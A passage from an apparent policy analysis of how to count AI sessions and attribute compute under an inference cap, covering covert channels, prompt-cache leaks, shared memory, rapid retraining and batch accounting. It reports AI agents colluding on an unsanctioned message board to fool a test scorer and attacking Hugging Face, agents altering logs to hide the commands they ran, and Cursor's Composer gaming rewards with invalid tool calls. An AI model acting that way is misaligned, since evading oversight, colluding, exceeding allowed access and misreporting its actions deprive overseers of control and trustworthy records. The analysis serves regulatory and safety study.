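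The tolerance raises a problem that goes back to a 1973 note by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) retells Lampson's example, in which a program works on a customer's confidential data and sends its owner a bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill, making the bill a covert channel, a route for information that nobody intended as one. Lampson suggested removing covert channels where possible and otherwise reducing how much they can carry.

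Schroeder de Witt argues that reducing a channel's capacity may not reduce the harm when AI agents are at both ends. Agents with similar knowledge can work out which fact matters most without discussing it, and use the whole channel to send it. A single bit may be enough, for example to reveal whether a person is likely to default on a loan. The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and concerns secrets rather than compute.

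A tiny leak between sessions is only partly relevant to counting them, because it could be enough to start a joint action but would be a slow way to share work. One bit could tell twelve million agents to act now, but it couldn't tell them what the others had discovered. Suppose a subagent sends a 500-token summary through a channel that carries one bit a second. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so the summary takes over two hours. If both sessions used the same model to compress the text, at the log-perplexity of 0.8 mentioned earlier, it might take ten minutes.

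### What audits of prompt caches found

Caching is a well-documented way for one customer's requests to affect what another customer sees. When a request begins with text that the provider has recently processed, the reply usually starts sooner, and some providers also report how many tokens came from the cache. A customer who shares a cache with others can therefore find out whether one of them has recently sent a particular text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) describes statistical tests that show how widely a provider shares its cache. According to *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), most providers have since confined each cache to one account or organisation.

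Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, using one model from each and about 9,000 requests in total. A simulated victim sent a random text of 4,096 tokens, and a simulated attacker then sent a text with the same first 3,891 tokens. When both used the provider directly through separate accounts, Fahey found no sign of a shared cache. But when both went through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many providers' models, all three caches leaked between customers. At Groq every request that should have missed the cache hit it, at OpenAI 4.8% did, and at Fireworks the difference in response times was far too large to be chance. The leak stopped when customers used their own credentials with the provider.

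The providers had separated accounts correctly, but OpenRouter sent all its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider saw one large customer. An inference cap applied per account would likewise add up the compute of all OpenRouter's customers. To avoid that, OpenRouter would have to pass on an identifier for each customer, which is also how Fahey suggests separating the caches.

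These leaks are a serious privacy problem, but they are weak evidence that the customers form one system. A shared cache mainly changes how quickly a reply begins and should leave its content almost unchanged. Someone using the cache as a covert channel learns whether one particular text is there, a single yes or no per request. Passing on the 500-token summary this way would take hundreds of requests even with good compression. Fahey's tests cover only three models, and providers may have changed their caches since.

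### The agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to work alone cooperated with each other. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how they cooperated. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, sent two staff members and a contractor to spend six days at OpenAI, where they worked through about 1,300 agent transcripts.

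About 1,200 agents found one another on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that scored the test. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

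The agents divided up their work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The group also developed conventions such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared equipment. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, because the results would help the rest, and others recruited agents for these experiments.

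METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. However, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR can't tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and found that these made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

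Most of the counting rules discussed earlier would not have counted the agents in this incident as one system. A session rule would have counted 1,200 small systems. An agent-tree rule would have done little better, because OpenAI's test software had started the agents and the coordinator was directing agents it hadn't started. The agents didn't all share the same weights either, since about 95% were copies of an unreleased research model and the other 5% were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a rule based on the principal would have counted them all together, because they all belonged to OpenAI.

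For the same reason, the incident is weaker evidence about a chat service for strangers. The agents had a common principal, similar tasks, and tools that let them write outside their own sessions, and a schoolchild's chat has none of these. The risk is greater for unrelated customers' agents that can install software and edit files, since each has many places to leave a message. The incident also doesn't show that the cap is at the right level, because at 10^13 FLOP/s each, the 1,200 agents together would have used about 0.01% of Aguirre's limit.

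The test shows that a provider can sincerely declare its sessions isolated and be wrong within a day. Over 50 agents were using the message board a few hours after its first message, so a certificate of isolation issued before the test would have been out of date by that evening.

### Copies that behave alike without communicating

A harder objection to counting sessions separately is that copies of one model may act as a group without exchanging anything, as Kulveit suggested. Non-interference doesn't address this, because sessions can act in the same way at the same time without affecting one another.

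Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies of a model agree. They gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others were offered a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and the rest were offered one for giving a different answer. Each model answered each request 50 times under each instruction, with no memory of its other answers, giving 28,800 replies in total. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

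| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The copies agreed four times as often as people even when they had no incentive to. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish this built-in similarity from the adjustments models make when they are rewarded for matching or differing. Copies of Google's Gemma3-27B agreed 92% of the time with no incentive, 92% when rewarded for matching and 93% when rewarded for differing, so they apparently did not take the partner into account at all. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time with no incentive, 85% when rewarded for matching and 12% when rewarded for differing. They seem to have predicted the other copy's answer.

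Another experiment suggests that most of the agreement occurs without any attempt to coordinate. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments on people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their score is the chance that two participants choose the same option, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice would give 1. On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.12 when they simply picked an option and 1.85 when they tried to match a partner. Meta's Llama models went only from 2.02 to 2.24, and Alibaba's Qwen models from 1.77 to 1.92. Trying to coordinate raised the models' scores much less than people's because the models already agreed so often.

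Copies also don't seem to behave very differently when they know they are dealing with themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a game in which each player decides how much to put into a common pot. Telling a model it was playing against itself changed its contributions by at most four points and sometimes made it less generous. In a test by Ballestero and colleagues, telling models that their partner was an identical copy made little difference on average. This is only modest evidence against Kulveit's suggestion, because the tasks were simple and he was thinking about more capable systems.

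Similarity can even make a group of copies less useful. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, asked copies of four small models to choose between a true and a false answer, mostly on topics that people get wrong. Copies of the same model tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For N copies with correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasters that would carry as much information is

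N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.68, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and twelve million are worth less than 1.5. Asking more copies the same question adds almost nothing. This doesn't apply to projects such as the Bun port, where each agent does a different part of the work. But dividing up the work generally takes communication, or a person or program that hands out the parts, and the four conditions would cover both.

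Correlated behaviour can still do harm. If twelve million people ask the same model on the same morning whether their bank is safe, and it tells most of them to withdraw their money, the bank may fail. A speed limit would not prevent this, because a slower model would give the same advice. A greater variety of models might help, since Begin and colleagues found that the correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.40 between different models.

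Counting correlated sessions as one system would also combine models from competing companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were later known. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed the models separately. If a correlation of 0.68 made copies one system, these three models would be one system too. The figures come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but a legal threshold based on correlation would have the same problem.

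*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that the amount of excess agreement also depends on how much agreement one expects. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so on two-option questions they would agree 58% of the time. But if 70% of the questions are easy for everyone and the other 30% mislead everyone, the models will agree every time, even if they are unrelated. A regulator would have to judge how hard each question was before deciding how much agreement was suspicious.

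Sessions can behave alike without acting together. The agents in July responded to what others had done, took on different tasks, and gave up their own chances for the sake of the group, and copies that all name the same city do none of these things. A rule could therefore ignore agreement by itself and count sessions together when one session's conduct depends on what others have done, or when someone has given them parts of one plan. None of these experiments tested whether capable agents could carry out a complicated plan just by predicting each other.

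### Who would have to prove isolation

Aguirre says to assume that sessions are dependent, which leaves the provider to prove that they are independent. If that proof requires strict non-interference, no shared service could provide it. Schroeder de Witt adds that trained agents have no complete specification to check them against, so a provider can't certify everything they might do.

Presuming that sessions are isolated until a regulator disproves it has the opposite weakness. The provider holds the logs, so the regulator may never see the evidence it needs. The provider may not have that evidence either. Ansari's list of threats includes a single user who poses as many and a company that lies about which model it is running. Even an honest provider could fail to detect such a user, and a dishonest provider could invent customers.

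Courts often separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade, and an inference cap could do the same. For example, the law might presume that sessions are separate if they belong to different verified customers, can send output only to their own user, and don't share a cache or memory across accounts. The provider would have to document these facts, and the regulator could rebut the presumption with signs of coordination, such as common payment details or thousands of sessions that start within the same second. Agents with tools and a common principal wouldn't be presumed separate. Above Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, or 100,000 sessions in the earlier examples, their operator would have to show why they shouldn't count together.

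Such a rule would cost little to apply to most ordinary chats, but contested cases would be expensive. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits in its six days at OpenAI. It has also called for independent inquiries after incidents of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists whether model instances colluded among the questions those inquiries should answer. Investigators would need deep access, and a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The July transcripts came from OpenAI's own tests, but an inquiry into customers' agents would mean reading customers' work.

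Auditors could instead test for hidden channels by posing as another agent and seeing whether any agent answers. Schroeder de Witt expects this to stop working once agents can authenticate their messages, because they will recognise an impostor. Logs aren't completely reliable either, since in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. A provider that relies on its logs to prove isolation would also have to show that its agents couldn't alter those logs.

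## Memory, continual learning and training on user data

A session can affect one that starts after it has ended if it leaves behind something the later session reads. AI companies now build this into their products. ChatGPT remembers its users' earlier chats, some agents keep working for days between conversations, and at least one company retrains a model on its users' reactions several times a day. These practices all break the condition that separate sessions share no store, so a strict reading of that condition would make nearly every user of a popular service part of one system. Whether that makes sense depends on how much information passes through the store and how quickly.

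| Link | What it stores | Who writes to it | Who reads it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal memory | Facts and preferences from one user's chats | That user's chats and a background process | The same user's later chats | Until a later chat |
| Shared memory | A team's notes, documents and facts | Team members and their agents | Anyone with access | Seconds to a day |
| Always-on agent | Its memory and the contents of its own computer | Its owner, connected apps and the agent itself | The agent, wherever its owner contacts it | Little or none |
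| Periodic retraining | Changes to the weights | Users whose chats the provider trains on | Everyone who uses the new model | Often months |
| Rapid updating | Changes to the weights | Users, through their reactions | Everyone who uses the model | 1.5 to 5 hours |

### One person's memory

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, launched in April 2024, took notes only during a conversation, usually because the user had asked it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that, since April 2025, has also read a user's past chats and written a summary for future ones. After a trip, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the process can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. If a user stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what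 ChatGPT has remembered from them for deletion within 30 days.

If a session is defined by the history that passes from one step to the next, memory could join years of one person's chats into a single long-running system, because each chat starts from a summary of the others. This hardly matters under a speed limit, since chats on different days don't run at once. Someone with one chat open uses about the same FLOP/s whether memory is on or off. The total compute is also far below Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. At 17 minutes a day, a year of chats on the 100-billion model takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

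Users can also stop chats from sharing memory, sometimes in only one direction. A temporary chat can use existing memories but doesn't add to them. Chats in a project with project-only memory can draw on one another but not on anything outside the project. A regulator who counted chats that share memory as one system would therefore need to know each user's settings. Counting each account as one system is simpler and gives nearly the same answer for a person with a few chats open.

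It is less clear whose compute the background process uses. Suppose that it handles 10,000 tokens a day for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). If the whole process counts as one system that OpenAI runs for itself, it takes 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s on the 100-billion model, or 28% of Aguirre's cap. If each user's summary counts separately, each one averages about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Counting them separately seems better, because the process doesn't combine different users' chats. OpenAI has cut the compute needed to offer the feature to free users about fivefold, but doesn't say how much it uses, so the 10,000 tokens are a guess.

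### Memory that a team shares

Kindo, a small vendor of AI agents, separates private memory from shared memory. In Kindo's *Use Memory*, a chat uses the employee's own memory, while a conversation with an agent uses the agent's. A fact that one employee gives an agent can therefore come up when a colleague later uses that agent. Because shared memory crosses the usual boundary between users, it stays off unless both the organisation's administrator and the agent's author turn it on.

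In September 2026 OpenAI launched Space in ChatGPT, where colleagues and their agents work on shared documents called Pages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that sharing a Page doesn't reveal anyone's private chats or memory, but everyone who can view the Page sees what others add. A user can also give a Page a standing instruction, such as to check a Slack channel every day and record the findings, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch. Ten employees' agents could build a joint notebook this way without exchanging messages.

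A rule that combined all sessions with a shared store would group too many together. If the 24,000 employees in the earlier example all chat with a model that consults one company handbook, the rule would add up all their sessions, even though reading the same handbook doesn't let the sessions affect each other. A notebook that 50 agents read and change all day is much better evidence of a joint project. A regulator could tell the two cases apart from access logs, which record who wrote and who read, without seeing the notes themselves.

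### Agents that keep working between conversations

OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots on 29 September 2026. The user gives a dot a goal, connects apps to it and decides what it may do without asking. Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and has its own cloud computer. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carries its context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams. Since late October some American users have been able to text their dots. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) compares dots with Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bots and Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

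Treating each conversation as one system works poorly for a dot, which also works between conversations. A dot can pursue several projects at once, so it can't be defined by a single goal, and the natural unit is its owner's account. At 300 tokens a second, which 凤凰网 gives as the top speed of OpenAI's fastest service for Astra, a dot would use 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s on the 100-billion model, six times as much as an ordinary session. Even a hundred dots running at that speed for one person would use less than a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap.

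If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users each ran a dot around the clock at the speed of an ordinary session, the twelve million dots would together use as much compute as the chat service in the earlier example. If a rule presumes that chats are separate because each can send its output only to its own user, it shouldn't presume the same of dots, which can post to Slack or edit a Page that other people's dots read.

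OpenAI's safeguards reduce the problem. A dot with no task does what the company calls proactive research, using connections that let it read but not send messages or change anything. An idle dot could therefore pick up a plan from a shared Page but couldn't pass one on. Once its owner lets it edit documents, it can do both. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July found ways to write to each other that OpenAI hadn't intended, so a regulator would want to check what dots can actually do as well as their settings.

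### Retraining on conversations

When a provider trains a new model on its users' conversations, some of what users wrote can affect the model's weights and therefore all of its replies. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces.

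If the schoolchild uses a personal account and the research firm a business one, the child's chats could therefore influence the firm's agents through the next model, but the firm's work wouldn't influence the child's chats. The delay is usually long, since most providers release a new model only every few months, according to Jain (2025) in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

If a link this weak were enough to join sessions, all users' sessions with a retrained model would count as one system. That rule is nearly the same as counting by weights and has the same fault.

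Retraining could also count toward Aguirre's other cap, on total compute, because his causal definition includes the work that prepared a model's training data. On the 100-billion model, the 3.2 quadrillion tokens that Google processed in a month took about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training a model on two months of that traffic would put it past 10^27 FLOP before counting the training itself. A provider would train on only a selection, and tracing might stop at the parts that people wrote. The total cap still discourages retraining on a very large scale, without treating the users as one system.

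### A model updated several times a day

Cursor, which makes a code editor, can update its Tab model in hours rather than months. The model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In September 2025 the model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. At that rate, each new version could draw on 25 to 33 million requests.

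Jain explains the method with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It gives the model a reward of 0.75 for each accepted suggestion, −0.25 for each rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

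which is positive only if p is above 25%. Cursor then adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded choices more likely, using an estimate of the direction that raises the average reward fastest:

direction = average of [reward × gradient of log(probability of the choice)].

The estimate is valid only if the choices came from the version of the model that Cursor is adjusting. Each adjustment makes the earlier data slightly out of date, so Cursor has a strong reason to release new versions quickly. According to Jain, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28% more often.

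Cursor later used a similar approach on Composer, a model that writes and edits code as an agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error.

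Rapid updating can also spread bad behavior. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. In another case, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Training on some users' sessions had changed how the model behaved for others, until Cursor noticed and corrected the rewards.

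### A way to grade the link

One way to compare these links is to ask how long one session would need to pass a 500-token summary to another. The report of a single subagent was this long in an earlier example, and without compression it takes about 8,500 bits. This measure is an illustration, not an existing proposal:

time to pass a summary = (8,500 ÷ bits passed per update, rounded up) × time between updates.

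The number of bits passed per update is either what one user contributes to the update or that user's equal share of the store's capacity, whichever is smaller. The equal share measures dilution because it shrinks as more users share the same capacity.

Suppose a billion people each contribute a month of chats to the monthly retraining of a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. The weights can hold 1.6 × 10^12 bits, so they can keep at most 1,600 bits per person on average, even if they hold nothing else. At that rate, passing the summary would take six monthly retrains.

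Suppose the model is updated hourly and learns only from the decisions of a million programmers, who each accept or reject 1,000 suggestions an hour. Each decision carries at most one bit, so each programmer contributes up to 1,000 bits an hour, far less than an equal share of the capacity. At that rate, the summary would take nine hourly updates.

Suppose 100 agents on one project read and write a shared scratchpad file that holds up to a million tokens, and each agent checks it every ten seconds. One agent can write a whole summary to the file at once, and the others will have it within ten seconds.

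| Link | Bits passed per update | Time between updates | Time to pass a summary | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retrain | 1,600 | 1 month | 6 months | Ignore |
| Hourly update | 1,000 | 1 hour | 9 hours | Report and test |
| Shared scratchpad | 8,500 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | Add the compute together |

The last column uses arbitrary thresholds. A regulator would add sessions together if a summary could pass between them in under an hour, and ignore the link if it took more than a month. For delays in between, the operator would have to report the updates and test what information they can carry.

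The estimate for the hourly update could be much too low. If the model trained on the users' text as well as their decisions, someone who wrote 10,000 tokens in an hour would contribute 170,000 bits, and the summary could in principle pass in a single update. Models seldom memorise text they have seen once, so the true figure would probably be far lower, but it is better to measure it. An auditor could place a random string in one group of accounts, wait for the next update and check whether other accounts can get the model to reproduce it. The test should use many accounts repeating the same string, because people who wanted to send a message would try to get more than an equal share of the weights.

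The measure also compares sessions in pairs, so it misses their combined effect. If a million programmers each contribute 1,000 bits an hour, the model receives up to a billion bits an hour, and all of them get the improved model. The service could improve quickly even if no two users could hold a conversation through the updates. A law could treat this as training and limit the compute used for updates.

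### Whether all software learns from its users

A provider could object that all software learns from its users, so this kind of link should never count. Spam filters learn from the messages people report, and traffic maps learn from drivers' phones within minutes, but nobody thinks the drivers in a city form one system. These examples are a good reason not to treat sessions as one system merely because data flows between them, even when it flows quickly.

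The comparison breaks down because a language model's updates can carry more than a map's. A driver's phone sends the map traffic speeds, but it can't pass on a plan. A language model's weights can carry a method, as Composer's broken tool requests show, and in principle they could carry the solution to a problem. If other sessions receive that solution while they are still working on the problem, the update works like a message between colleagues. The reply therefore weakens once a useful finding can reach other sessions before they finish their work.

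Updates would have to arrive every minute or so to affect the job that 100 subagents finished in 220 seconds. Cursor's five-hour cycle is too slow for that, but it would produce more than 50 new versions during a project as long as the 11-day Bun port. On the estimate above, hourly updates could carry 29 summaries from one session to another in that time, which is slow compared with a scratchpad but enough to share a few important results. So the reply is convincing for monthly retraining, and for ordinary chats under any update schedule in use today. It is doubtful for agents that work for days on a model updated every few hours, and it would fail if updates came every few minutes and carried whole summaries.

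An always-on agent that manages a budget for a year would still be working when each monthly retrain arrived, so comparing the update interval with the length of the task would wrongly count it as one system with everyone else's agents. At a rate of one summary every six months, it could receive only two from any one session in that year, so the amount of information the updates carry must also be part of the test.

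Cursor's plans could change both the delays and the groups of users. Users now usually react within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer in the background and receive feedback less often. Each reaction would then carry more information, because the user would be judging a finished piece of work. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to single organisations. If a firm's thousand engineers and their agents trained a model that only they used, each would contribute about a thousandth of every update instead of a millionth, and they might well be working on the same product. The firm would struggle to argue that its sessions were as separate as the drivers in a city. But a rule based on the principal would already count those sessions together, because they share one principal, without measuring the updates.

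## Dividing the compute of a shared batch among sessions and agents

A regulator can compare an account, a session or an agent tree with a cap only if someone knows how much compute it used. Providers mix unrelated customers' requests on the same chips, so they have to divide the compute among them afterwards. Most research on how to do this is for billing and carbon reporting. Nobody seems to have developed a method for a legal cap, so the formula and most of the rules below are illustrations.

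### How a server handles many requests at once

A server works in steps. In each step, the chips run the model once on tokens from every request in the batch. The model first reads a new request's prompt, many tokens at a time, and the server stores the intermediate results in the request's key-value (KV) cache. The model then writes the reply one token per step. Each new token depends on the whole conversation so far, but the server can reuse the cached results instead of processing the earlier text again.

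In continuous batching, requests join and leave the batch between steps. One step might produce the schoolchild's 40th token and the research firm's 900th while processing part of a long document that an insurer has just sent.

Sharing a step saves a lot of energy because the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory in every step, however many requests it contains. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used by an H100 running a model with 7 billion parameters. A writing step used 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256, or about three and a half times as much.

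A counter on the chip can't show how much of a shared batch's compute went to each user. The chip multiplies the weights by one large block of numbers that contains every request's tokens, and the counter records the size of the whole multiplication. The chip's energy meter also gives only a total. However, the scheduler, the program that chooses which tokens to process in each step, has to track which token belongs to which request so that it can return the replies. The provider's software can therefore divide a batch's compute among its users.

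### A formula and a batch of 64

The simplest rule charges each request for its tokens:

compute of a request = F × new input tokens + C × cached input tokens + F × output tokens + a share of overhead.

F is the compute needed to fully process one token, which is 2 × 10^11 FLOP on the 100-billion-parameter model. C is the compute needed for a cached token. It should be much lower than F but not zero, because the model still uses the stored text each time it generates a token. Setting C at a tenth of F is an assumption. Overhead is the compute that the token counts don't cover, such as running safety filters.

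Suppose a server runs 64 requests together for one minute. Fifty-six are from unrelated chats, and eight come from separate agents in one agent tree. The agents have long histories, most of them cached. The token counts account for 6.08 × 10^16 FLOP, but the chips' counters show 7.6 × 10^16. The provider divides the difference, which is overhead, among the requests in proportion to their other compute.

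| | Each chat | Each agent |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 20,000 |
| Output tokens | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| FLOP before overhead | 8 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 |
| FLOP with overhead | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Whole group, with overhead | 5.6 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 |

Over the minute, each chat uses about 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s and the agent tree uses 3.3 × 10^14, or 26% of the batch's compute. The tree's share would be only 12.5% if the provider divided the total equally among the requests, and 50% if it counted every token in full, including cached ones. The treatment of cached input matters much more than the treatment of overhead. Dividing the overhead equally among the 64 requests would lower the tree's total only from 2 × 10^16 to 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP.

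A batch's energy use is harder to divide among requests than its arithmetic. In *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared token-based splits with the Shapley value from game theory, which assigns each request the extra energy it adds, averaged over every order in which the requests could have joined the batch. They measured the energy used by all 255 possible subsets of each group of eight requests. Splitting by tokens assigned roughly a quarter of a batch's energy to the wrong requests.

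The main reason is that the requests in a step share the energy of fetching the weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that this shared part made up between 11% and 90% of a batch's energy, depending on the workload. They showed that the Shapley value then reduces to a simple rule:

energy of a request = its own energy + the sum, over the steps it took part in, of (shared energy of the step ÷ number of requests in the step).

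Under this rule, a request's share depends on how many other requests are in the batch. When the same 32 requests ran in a batch of 256 instead of 32, their shares fell to between 29% and 86% of their earlier level. If a cap were set in energy, a project's recorded speed would fall whenever the service got busier, even though the project was doing the same work. A cap on FLOP mostly avoids this, because the arithmetic for one token is nearly the same whatever else is in the batch.

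Keeping these accounts takes little time. Luo, Wang and colleagues added a running ledger to vLLM, a widely used serving program. The ledger took 47 microseconds per step, or 0.7% of the average step time, and didn't measurably slow the service.

### Shared text, experts and discarded drafts

Suppose the eight agents all start from the same 20,000-token brief. The server processes it once, using 4 × 10^15 FLOP, and all eight use the result. In the energy tests, dividing the energy equally among the requests that used the text came within 0.2 to 1.1% of the Shapley value, compared with 2 to 13% when all of it was assigned to the first request. But a speed limit applies at the time of the work, before anyone knows how many later requests will use the text. A law could instead count all the compute against the agent tree or account that first processed the text, in the minute when it did so.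 This would favour later users, who get the text at a tenth of the price, but the bias should be small because most providers now confine each cache to one account or organisation.

However the provider divides the compute for the brief, the shares add up to the compute the chips used. Adding up the eight agents' totals from Aguirre's causal graphs would give a larger figure, because it would count the brief eight times.

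Mixture-of-experts models split some of their layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The natural rule is therefore to count only active parameters when dividing compute among sessions, since counting all of them would overstate the compute about 18 times. But this rule ignores traffic to and from memory. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different requests need different experts, so a server with a large batch may have to load nearly all 671 billion parameters. The rule therefore undercounts a session that needs an expert no other session is using.

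To include this traffic, a regulator would need a log of which tokens went to which experts. In the energy tests, splitting each expert's energy use among the requests that used it was more accurate than an equal split in all 12 cases. Ansari notes that every mixture-of-experts model generates this routing data internally, but none of the large providers he studied makes it available to customers.

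Many servers also generate text faster with speculative decoding. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step and discards everything from the first mistake onward. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-42* that drafts are usually two to eight tokens long, because the large model rejects so many. Suppose each draft has four tokens, and the large model accepts two on average and adds one of its own. It then processes five tokens for every three it delivers, so each chat's 3,000 output tokens take 10^15 FLOP instead of 6 × 10^14. A drafting model with 5 billion parameters would add only 4 × 10^13 FLOP.

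The rule should count every token the server processes for a request, including rejected drafts. This biases it against users whose text is hard to predict, because it attributes more compute to them for a reply of the same length. Counting only the delivered tokens would understate the compute used for writing by about 40%. Aguirre's causal test gives an odd result when the large model always picks its most probable token and checks the drafts correctly. The final text is then the same whatever the small model drafted, so strictly the drafts wouldn't count at all, although they made the reply arrive sooner.

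### Idle chips and DeepSeek's separate machines

At night, one chat might be the only request on a machine with eight H100s, which are together rated at 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Attributing the whole machine to that chat would make it appear to use 800 times the 10^13 FLOP/s it actually uses. It is better to leave idle capacity out. Luo, Wang and colleagues also exclude the energy a server uses when it has no requests, because no request causes it. However, this method misses capacity that a project holds in reserve. A firm with its own rented machines could go from almost no use to full speed in a second, and only a count of the chips would reveal this in advance.

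DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of its serving system on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The figures show the effect of using separate machines for reading and writing, though they are old and the service was small, with less than 1% of the tokens Google was processing in May 2026. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the totals for 24 hours of traffic on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. The last three rows of the table are calculated from those totals, using the formula above.

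| | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 24 hours | 608 billion, of which 342 billion cached | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second on one machine | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Machines in use, on average | 95 | 131 |
| Share of the machines | 42% | 58% |
| Share of the compute under the formula | 64% | 36% |

The combined number of machines processing input and generating output is within one of the average DeepSeek reported, about 227 machines with eight chips each. Generating output used more than half the machines but only slightly more than a third of the arithmetic, because chips doing this work spend more of their time waiting for memory. An output token took about 2.5 times as much machine time as a new input token. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a ratio of about 2.3 in a separate test on 96 H100s with 2,000-token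 inputs.

The formula therefore undercounts the hardware behind sessions that mostly write and overcounts it for sessions that mostly read. This matters if the law measures the capacity of the chips instead of the arithmetic they perform. DeepSeek's traffic comes to about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s under the formula, which is below Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18. The H800 chips that served the traffic were together rated at about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is above the threshold.

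Splitting a request across separate machines also makes it harder to track. One machine reads the prompt, then the KV cache moves to another, which writes the reply. Unless the request keeps the same identifier on both, each machine's log shows only part of it. An inspector who saw only the machines that write replies would miss most of what agents do, because agents read far more than they write.

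### How requests in a batch affect one another

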